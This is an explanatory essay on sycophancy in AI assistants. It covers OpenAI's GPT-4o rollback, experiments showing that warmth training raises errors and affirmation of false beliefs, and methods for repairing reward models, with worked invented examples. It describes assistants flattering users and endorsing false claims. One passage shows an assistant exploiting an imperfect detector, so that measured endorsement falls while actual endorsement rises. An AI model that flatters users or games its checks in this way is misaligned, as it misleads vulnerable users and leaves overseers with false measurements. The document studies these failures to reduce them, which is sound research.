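The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account of 2 May, it also promised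 to add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and to let problems with an assistant's behaviour block a release, even when users in a trial like the result.

OpenAI later addressed a related but separate problem, emotional reliance on AI. In a post on sensitive conversations, it named this as one of three areas for safety improvements, alongside psychosis or mania and self-harm. It wants ChatGPT to offer support while guiding people towards friends, family or a professional where appropriate. Platformer reported the company's estimate that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people at the time.

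The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that more than 170 experts in psychiatry, psychology and medicine took part in that work. OpenAI says replies that break its rules became 65–80% less common, depending on the topic. Those figures measure compliance with the company's own rules in high-risk conversations, not how often the assistant takes the wrong side in an ordinary family quarrel. A person can also come to rely on an assistant even if it never endorses a false belief.

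### Training for warmth without a reward model

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to show what warmth does by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on a version of GPT-4o and four language models with openly available parameters, all released in 2024.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to make each reply warmer while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy, and checked a random sample of 50 rewrites. They then trained each model to imitate the rewrites. The main comparisons use the models after two passes through this data, by which point most of the gain in warmth had occurred.

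The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average effect was 7.4 points after adjusting for the model and the type of question. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but all four averages fall below that range, so 7.4 is a better guide to the typical effect.

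Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" The user hasn't claimed that coughing works, so the warm model's error isn't a case of agreeing with the user.

The gap between warm and original models changed when users added something personal or suggested a wrong answer:

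| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the assistant | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single personal context. Anger, happiness and closeness to the assistant made no clear difference. A warmer assistant might therefore be least reliable for users like the woman who can't stop crying about her sister, although the questions tested had checkable answers and weren't about family quarrels.

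Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. But much of the rise in errors doesn't depend on the user's belief. In the analysis that gave the 12.1-point gap, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher even when the message contained neither a false belief nor an emotion. Training for warmth seems to have made the models less accurate in general, and deference to the user seems to have added further errors.

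Several checks make it less likely that the training had simply damaged the models. The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm versions wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

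The most useful check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and they made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition. Training on rewritten replies therefore doesn't by itself explain the loss of accuracy. The warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth, and the warm ones were meant to include validating language as well as empathy and informal wording. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of gentle wording from that of acknowledgement, or rule out that some rewrites moved towards endorsing what the user said despite the instruction to keep the meaning.

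The models learned to imitate example replies through supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of those replies without scoring alternatives, so no reward model was used. The experiment shows that training a model to be warm can also lead it to agree with false beliefs. It doesn't show that a reward model's scores caused such agreement in any assistant, or that training with a reward model that favours warmth would have the same effect.

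The study by Ibrahim and colleagues makes the invented example of a bonus for warmth more plausible. In that example, endorsement of false beliefs rose because the starting assistant's warm replies already endorsed them more often. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and reluctance to contradict people go together in the human writing that language models learn from. When they used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warmer, instead of training them, accuracy often fell, though less consistently than after training. When users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. This suggests that warmth and error were already linked in these models before any warmth training.

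A researcher could test this directly by sampling a few hundred replies from the original model to each of many prompts that contain a false belief, without asking for a particular tone, and labelling each reply for warmth and for endorsement of the belief. If the warm replies endorse the belief more often, Theorem 1 predicts how much a reward for warmth alone would raise endorsement. The researcher could then train the model on that reward and compare the result with the prediction. If endorsement rose much more than predicted, the training would have changed how the assistant behaves within each tone, as well as how often it uses a warm one.

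### A user profile can have a similar effect

An assistant can also agree more because of what it reads just before it replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who also ran the rubric training experiment, gave 14 finished models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message designed to invite agreement. When the profile matched the user, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average, and by between 0.3 and 21.4 points in individual models. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the matching profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The users were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't measure how much memory features in real products affect agreement. Each model's parameters were the same with and without a profile, so a reward model's scores can't explain the difference between the two conditions, though earlier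 training may have made the models sensitive to profiles.

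## Reducing unwarranted validation without losing warmth

Before changing a reward model that favours validating replies, a developer has to decide how much of that preference is a fault. Researchers disagree about this, and the decision affects which data to collect and what to train on.

### Two views of the aim

One view is that much of the validation in preference data is warranted and worth keeping. The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues supports this view, because people favoured agreement when the user had the facts right and disliked replies that objected to a sound claim. On this view, a developer should correct the comparisons in which the user was wrong and keep rewarding agreement with true claims. The developer should also count wrong objections, because a test for flattery alone can't detect whether the correction has made the model object to true claims.

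Anderson and colleagues think judges' preferences between single replies are the wrong training target when people want help with their lives. A judge picks what seems best at the end of one reply, whereas a therapist or mentor earns trust partly by saying unwelcome things. They cite press reports of users who sank into delusions over days or weeks of conversation, losing sleep and withdrawing from other people while the assistant stayed enthusiastic. Such harm rarely comes from one terrible reply, and each reply may look supportive when read alone, so even carefully checked comparisons of single replies could miss it.

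They want providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode, which users can choose, that developers train and test for long-term well-being. Other modes could still aim for approval. A developer would follow users for days or weeks and measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards their goals. The assistant's score would also fall if its advice harmed other people, such as the sister in the story of the missed birthday dinner. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

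The main difficulty is working out which replies deserve credit or blame. If the woman reports a month later that she regrets not calling her sister, that one answer is the only feedback on dozens of replies, and other events that month may also have affected her decision. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that people may resist heavy-handed guidance.

The two views differ most when the user is right. Suppose the sister did stay away on purpose, and the woman plans never to speak to her again. On the first view, the assistant should confirm the fact and may treat the plan as her decision. A coach might ask whether she will still want that in a year. If the railway did cancel the train, though, both views favour a kind correction. The repairs below address that case, and none measures long-term well-being.

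### Rebalancing the comparisons

The simplest fix keeps the same comparisons but changes how much each one counts. The developer labels the user's claim in each comparison as valid or invalid, then multiplies that comparison's loss by a weight.

In the invented dataset, 80% of comparisons concern distress and 20% concern a false belief. Giving each distress comparison a weight of 0.625 and each false-belief comparison a weight of 2.5 makes each group half of the total. In the simplest reward model, which gives all validating replies the same bonus, that bonus then falls from 0.75 to 0.30. The model still rewards endorsement of false beliefs, and it undervalues acknowledgement of distress even more than before, since raters' choices in the distress comparisons imply a lead of 1.10 for acknowledgement. Removing the bonus altogether would require giving the false-belief comparisons about 71%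 of the weight, and the model would then not reward acknowledgement at all.

Rebalancing works better if the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A model with a separate bonus for each kind fits the raters' choices under either set of weights, scoring validating replies 1.10 higher on distress prompts and 0.41 lower on false-belief prompts. Making this distinction raises accuracy by 4 percentage points with the original weights and by 10 with equal weights, so rebalancing makes it more worthwhile to learn.

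Giving some comparisons more weight backfires if the raters chose badly. In HH-RLHF, when exactly one of the two replies agreed inappropriately, raters picked it about 58% of the time. Giving these comparisons more weight would strengthen the preference the developer wants to remove, so the developer first has to check the choices against the facts and reverse or drop those that reward a false claim. A careless choice in the smaller group also counts two and a half times as much as before.

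Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reweighting, but their training experiment used rubric judges instead of a reward model, so it doesn't show how well reweighting works.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

If the existing comparisons don't separate endorsement from other qualities, a developer can write new ones that do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on reward models trained on the Skywork collection. They looked for comparisons in which neither reply showed a given feature, such as jargon or sycophancy, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected reply. They paired the altered reply with the original preferred reply, which was still labelled as the better one. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and examples from Chatbot Arena, which they included to limit the shift away from ordinary data.

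Across five features, average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the altered reply fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. But the improvement in agreement came from three features, which did not include sycophancy.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
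|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure, such as lists | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

Bharadwaj and colleagues call the 3.8-point rise for sycophancy an overcorrection. The reward models already chose the agreeable reply slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs pushed them further in that direction. Chance could also explain the rise, since the study used human choices on 100 sycophancy pairs and 3.8 points is at most about four of them. There is no sign that the method made the models better at judging agreeable replies.

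The design of the pairs may be part of the reason. The agreeable reply always lost, whether or not the user was right, so a model could learn to mark down agreement in general. The agreeable reply was also a rewrite of the worse reply, so the model could often predict the result without detecting the flattery. Besides endorsement, the rewrites could add acknowledgement and a friendlier tone, which the model might also have learned to mark down.

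A developer who wants to keep warmth needs different preference pairs. Some should compare a correction with an endorsement in the same tone, either both warm or both plain. The correction should win when the claim is false, and the endorsement should win when it is true. Because the tone matches within each pair, the reward model can't predict the winner by penalising kindness. It can't do so by penalising agreement either, because the right verdict depends on the facts. To decide how much weight warmth should get, people should also choose between warm and plain replies that make the same points. Nobody has tested this set of pairs on a reward model, and it needs prompts that contain the facts that decide each claim.

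### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues avoid retraining by changing the vector h, the model's internal representation of a prompt and reply, just before the model turns it into a score. They collect representations of replies with a feature and replies without it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

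h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, this removes that part completely. It is called a null-space projection. If the score is w·h + b, the new score is

r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p)

The first product, p·h, measures how strongly the feature appears in the representation, and w·p measures how much the scoring layer rewards it. If w·p is zero, the edit doesn't change the score.

This worked well for expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and after the edit the average drop was close to zero. The method also reduced some models' preference for answers in a particular position and several models' errors related to length. Removing the directions for length, uncertainty and position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

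Sycophancy was different. Fein and colleagues built its direction from answers that matched the user's suggestion and answers that didn't. The table shows the results of removing that direction. The middle column covers questions the model had got right without a suggestion, and the last column covers questions it had got wrong.

| Reward model and questions | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Accepts a right suggestion |
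|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, academic subjects | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| Allen Institute, school maths | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B, mixed reasoning | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B, academic subjects | 23.9% → 22.3% | 43.4% → 38.3% |

In the first row, the edit reduced harmful agreement by about 14 points and helpful agreement by 45. In school maths, the same model lost most of its helpful agreement and sided with wrong users even more often.

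Fein and colleagues attribute this to agreement lying along the same direction as useful signals. To check, they trained simple linear classifiers to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for distinguishing long answers from short ones. They found no single direction for bad agreement that an edit could remove without affecting good agreement.

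The larger Qwen-based Skywork model had the highest of those sycophancy scores, 0.77, and also sided least often with users who were wrong. This fits the idea that a reward model must represent whether the user is right before an edit can make use of that information, although five models are too few to establish it.

If the reward model has a direction for warmth, removing it would take away the reward for kind corrections but leave the reward for endorsement unchanged.

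### Editing neurons or the scoring layer

Two other methods from 2026 also correct a finished reward model, but only one of them was tested on sycophancy. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons (individual numbers computed inside the network) whose values rose or fell with five features: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Whenever the model scores a reply, they replace those values with their medians from a set of 500 examples. The later parts of the network then receive more similar values for two replies that differ in length.

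The method changed fewer than 2% of the neurons and had small effects on benchmarks. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for one model and from 86.68% to 86.80% for another. Both models got slightly worse when the better reply had fewer paragraph breaks. The method didn't target sycophancy. Extending it to do so would be hard because it needs a feature that a program can count in the reply, such as exclamation marks, and detecting false agreement requires checking the reply against the facts.

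Liu and colleagues did test *BIASREDUCER* on sycophancy. Their method changes only w, the weights in the scoring layer:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / (C·C + ε)) · C

C is the direction in which the representation varies with a feature, λ sets the strength of the edit, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For each feature, λ is set to the value that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a set amount. The method then picks which features to correct for each new set of replies.

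Two small assistants were trained on scores from a reward model built on Mistral 7B, once with the original scoring layer and once with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their replies. The assistant based on Qwen3 4B had a sycophancy score of 0.06 before training, 0.08 after training on the original reward and 0.04 after training on the edited one. For the assistant based on Llama 3.2 3B, the scores were 0.06, 0.11 and 0.03. Replacing the original reward with the edited one raised the Qwen assistant's judged quality from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 and left the Llama assistant's about the same.

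This seems to contradict Fein and colleagues' result, especially since the two edits are nearly the same. If p is C scaled to length 1 and ε is negligible, Liu and colleagues' edit changes a score by −λ(p·h)(w·p), which is the projection formula with λ in place of α. Liu and colleagues find the direction and choose the strength differently, and they can combine edits for several features.

The tests also measured different things. Fein and colleagues counted agreement with right and wrong users separately, so they could see warranted agreement disappear. Liu and colleagues' definition of sycophancy covers deference to the user in general, so a lower score could include some loss of warranted agreement. The edited reward also corrected other features and produced shorter replies, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the sycophancy edit. Their result is promising because it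 comes from trained assistants, but a developer should still repeat the test with users who are right.

### A penalty for endorsing false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty from its score during training:

corrected score = r − λA

A is 1 if the reply endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so the assistant can still earn full marks for agreeing with someone who is right. Shapira and colleagues set λ just high enough to stop training from making endorsement more common than in the starting assistant. Their Theorem 6 gives the value for each prompt:

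λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), or 0 if that is negative

β is again the strength of training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among endorsing and correcting replies. In the invented example where every endorsing reply gets a bonus of 0.75, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.75β), so λ is 0.75 for any β. Training at β = 1 without the penalty raised endorsement from 30% to 48%. The penalty cancels the bonus, so endorsement stays at 30%.

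Among assistants that satisfy this limit, the penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training, which helps preserve warmth. With the reward model that added 1 point for warm wording and nothing for endorsement, training at β = 1 raised the share of warm replies from 50% to 73%, but it also raised endorsement from 30% to 39%. A penalty of 0.41 returns endorsement to 30% and leaves 70% of replies warm. Removing the bonus for warmth would also keep endorsement at 30%, but only 50% of replies would be warm.

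The penalty doesn't bring endorsement below its starting rate. To reduce endorsement from 30% to 10% in the 0.75 example, a developer would need a penalty of about 2.1 at β = 1. A steady rate can also hide a change in the replies. In the example where 2% of endorsing replies contain a phrase that scores 4, the formula gives λ = 1.30 at β = 2. Endorsement stays at 30%, but 98% of the endorsing replies now contain the phrase.

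Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes too much computation for large-scale training, and the penalties may not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty, λ, for all prompts that contain false beliefs. It limits the average rate at which the model endorses those beliefs, so the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Shapira and colleagues proved these results but didn't train an assistant with the penalty. They credit an earlier test to Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 subtracted a measure of agreement from a reward model's score and found that best-of-N then chose fewer sycophantic replies. That test supports the basic idea, but it doesn't show whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of an assistant's other qualities than a cruder one. Shapira and colleagues leave that question for future work.

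### When the detector is wrong

The penalty depends on whether the prompt contains a false belief and whether the reply endorses it. Both judgements can go wrong when the user is grieving. A man whose wife has died might write, "I keep expecting her to walk through the door." A detector that interprets this literally could classify it as a false belief and "Of course you do" as an endorsement. The penalty would then apply to that reply but not to "She has died, so she will not come back."

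Suppose the starting assistant acknowledges the man's feelings in 60% of its replies, and the reward model gives those replies the same bonus of 0.75. Training at β = 1 would normally raise their share to 76%. Mistakenly penalising them by 0.75 cancels the bonus and keeps the share at 60%, so the assistant doesn't learn to give the kinder response more often. The share falls to 28% if the mistaken penalty is 2.1, the size that brings endorsement of false beliefs down to 10%.

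Even a fairly accurate detector of false beliefs can wrongly flag many messages that only express distress, if distress is much more common than false belief. Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages contain a false belief and the other 800 express distress without one. A detector that catches 90% of the first group and wrongly flags 10% of the second will flag 180 messages correctly and 80 wrongly, so nearly a third of its flags are mistakes.

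The developer can have people check the flagged prompts before training, since the prompts don't change. Replies are harder to check because the assistant keeps writing new ones, and the detector has to judge them as they appear. Shapira and colleagues warn that stance is often implicit, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach the assistant to exploit the detector's mistakes.

For example, suppose the detector misses one in five endorsing replies, such as those that build on a false belief without saying "you are right". With the 0.75 bonus, a penalty of 0.75 and β = 2, total endorsement rises from 30% to 42% because the missed replies keep their bonus, but the rate measured by the detector falls from 24% to 20%. A developer needs human readers, or at least a detector not used in training, to measure the result.

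### Overcorrection

Correcting a bias can reverse it, as happened with length. Older reward models often favoured long replies, so developers selected training data to remove that preference. Some newer models favour concise wrong answers over long correct ones, as the Allen Institute's model did on school maths. After Fein and colleagues removed the length direction, that model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct answer was long.

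Shinoda and colleagues report a clearer reversal. They tested a correction by other researchers that estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts that effect. One Llama-based reward model's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the part of RM-Bench where the better reply is also more elaborate in style, and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% where the better reply is plainer. The model was now more accurate when the better reply was the plainer one, but its overall accuracy had changed by less than a tenth of a point.

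The same thing could happen with validation. If a repair makes the model reject agreement with true claims, overall accuracy might not fall, because the model could also endorse fewer false claims. The assistant might then argue with people who are right, or drop the kind opening from its corrections. Fein and colleagues similarly warn that simple attempts to reduce sycophancy may suppress desirable agreement.

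### Checks before accepting a repair

A developer can test for both kinds of mistake by checking the order of matched replies. On prompts where the user holds a false belief and wants comfort, the warm correction should score above the plain one, and both should score above the warm endorsement. The invented audit of replies to the woman shows why the developer needs both conditions:

| Reply | Original score | After subtracting 0.9 from warm replies | After subtracting 0.5 from endorsing replies |
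|---|---|---|---|
| Warm correction | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Plain correction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warm endorsement | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Plain endorsement | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The original model fails because it scores the warm endorsement above the plain correction. Subtracting 0.9 from warm replies fixes that, but the plain correction then scores above the warm correction, so the model no longer rewards warmth. Subtracting 0.5 from endorsing replies instead puts the plain correction above the warm endorsement and keeps the warm correction above the plain one.

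That repair could still fail when the user is right. Suppose the sister has admitted that she stayed at home to make a point, and the reward model scores a warm reply that endorses the woman's claim at 1.6 and a warm reply that disputes it at 1.3. If the repair subtracts 0.5 from the endorsement here too, its score drops to 1.1 and the model favours the false reply. Each prompt with a false belief therefore needs a matching prompt in which the same belief is true and the endorsing reply should score higher.

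The checks should also include messages about grief or distress with no claim to correct, where a reply that acknowledges the feeling should normally score higher than one that ignores it. For code reviews, tax questions and messages that ask for a blunt answer, the preferred tone should be the one chosen by people who use such answers. A rule that the warmer reply must always score higher would build in the preference that the developer is trying to control.

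Averages can hide failures, so the developer should record the share of prompts on which the model ranks the replies correctly. If a model passes on 190 of 200 prompts, its true pass rate is probably between about 92% and 98%. The test prompts should differ from those used in the repair, and a different writer or language model should produce some of the replies. Otherwise, the model may pass by recognising the style of its training pairs.

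The developer should set the required pass rates before trying any repair, then repeat the checks with replies from the trained assistant. Human readers can count how often it endorses false beliefs, disputes true ones and acknowledges distress, and compare each rate with the starting assistant's. If it endorses false beliefs less often but also acknowledges grief less often, the developer should check whether the detector has wrongly flagged distress messages before deciding to raise the penalty.
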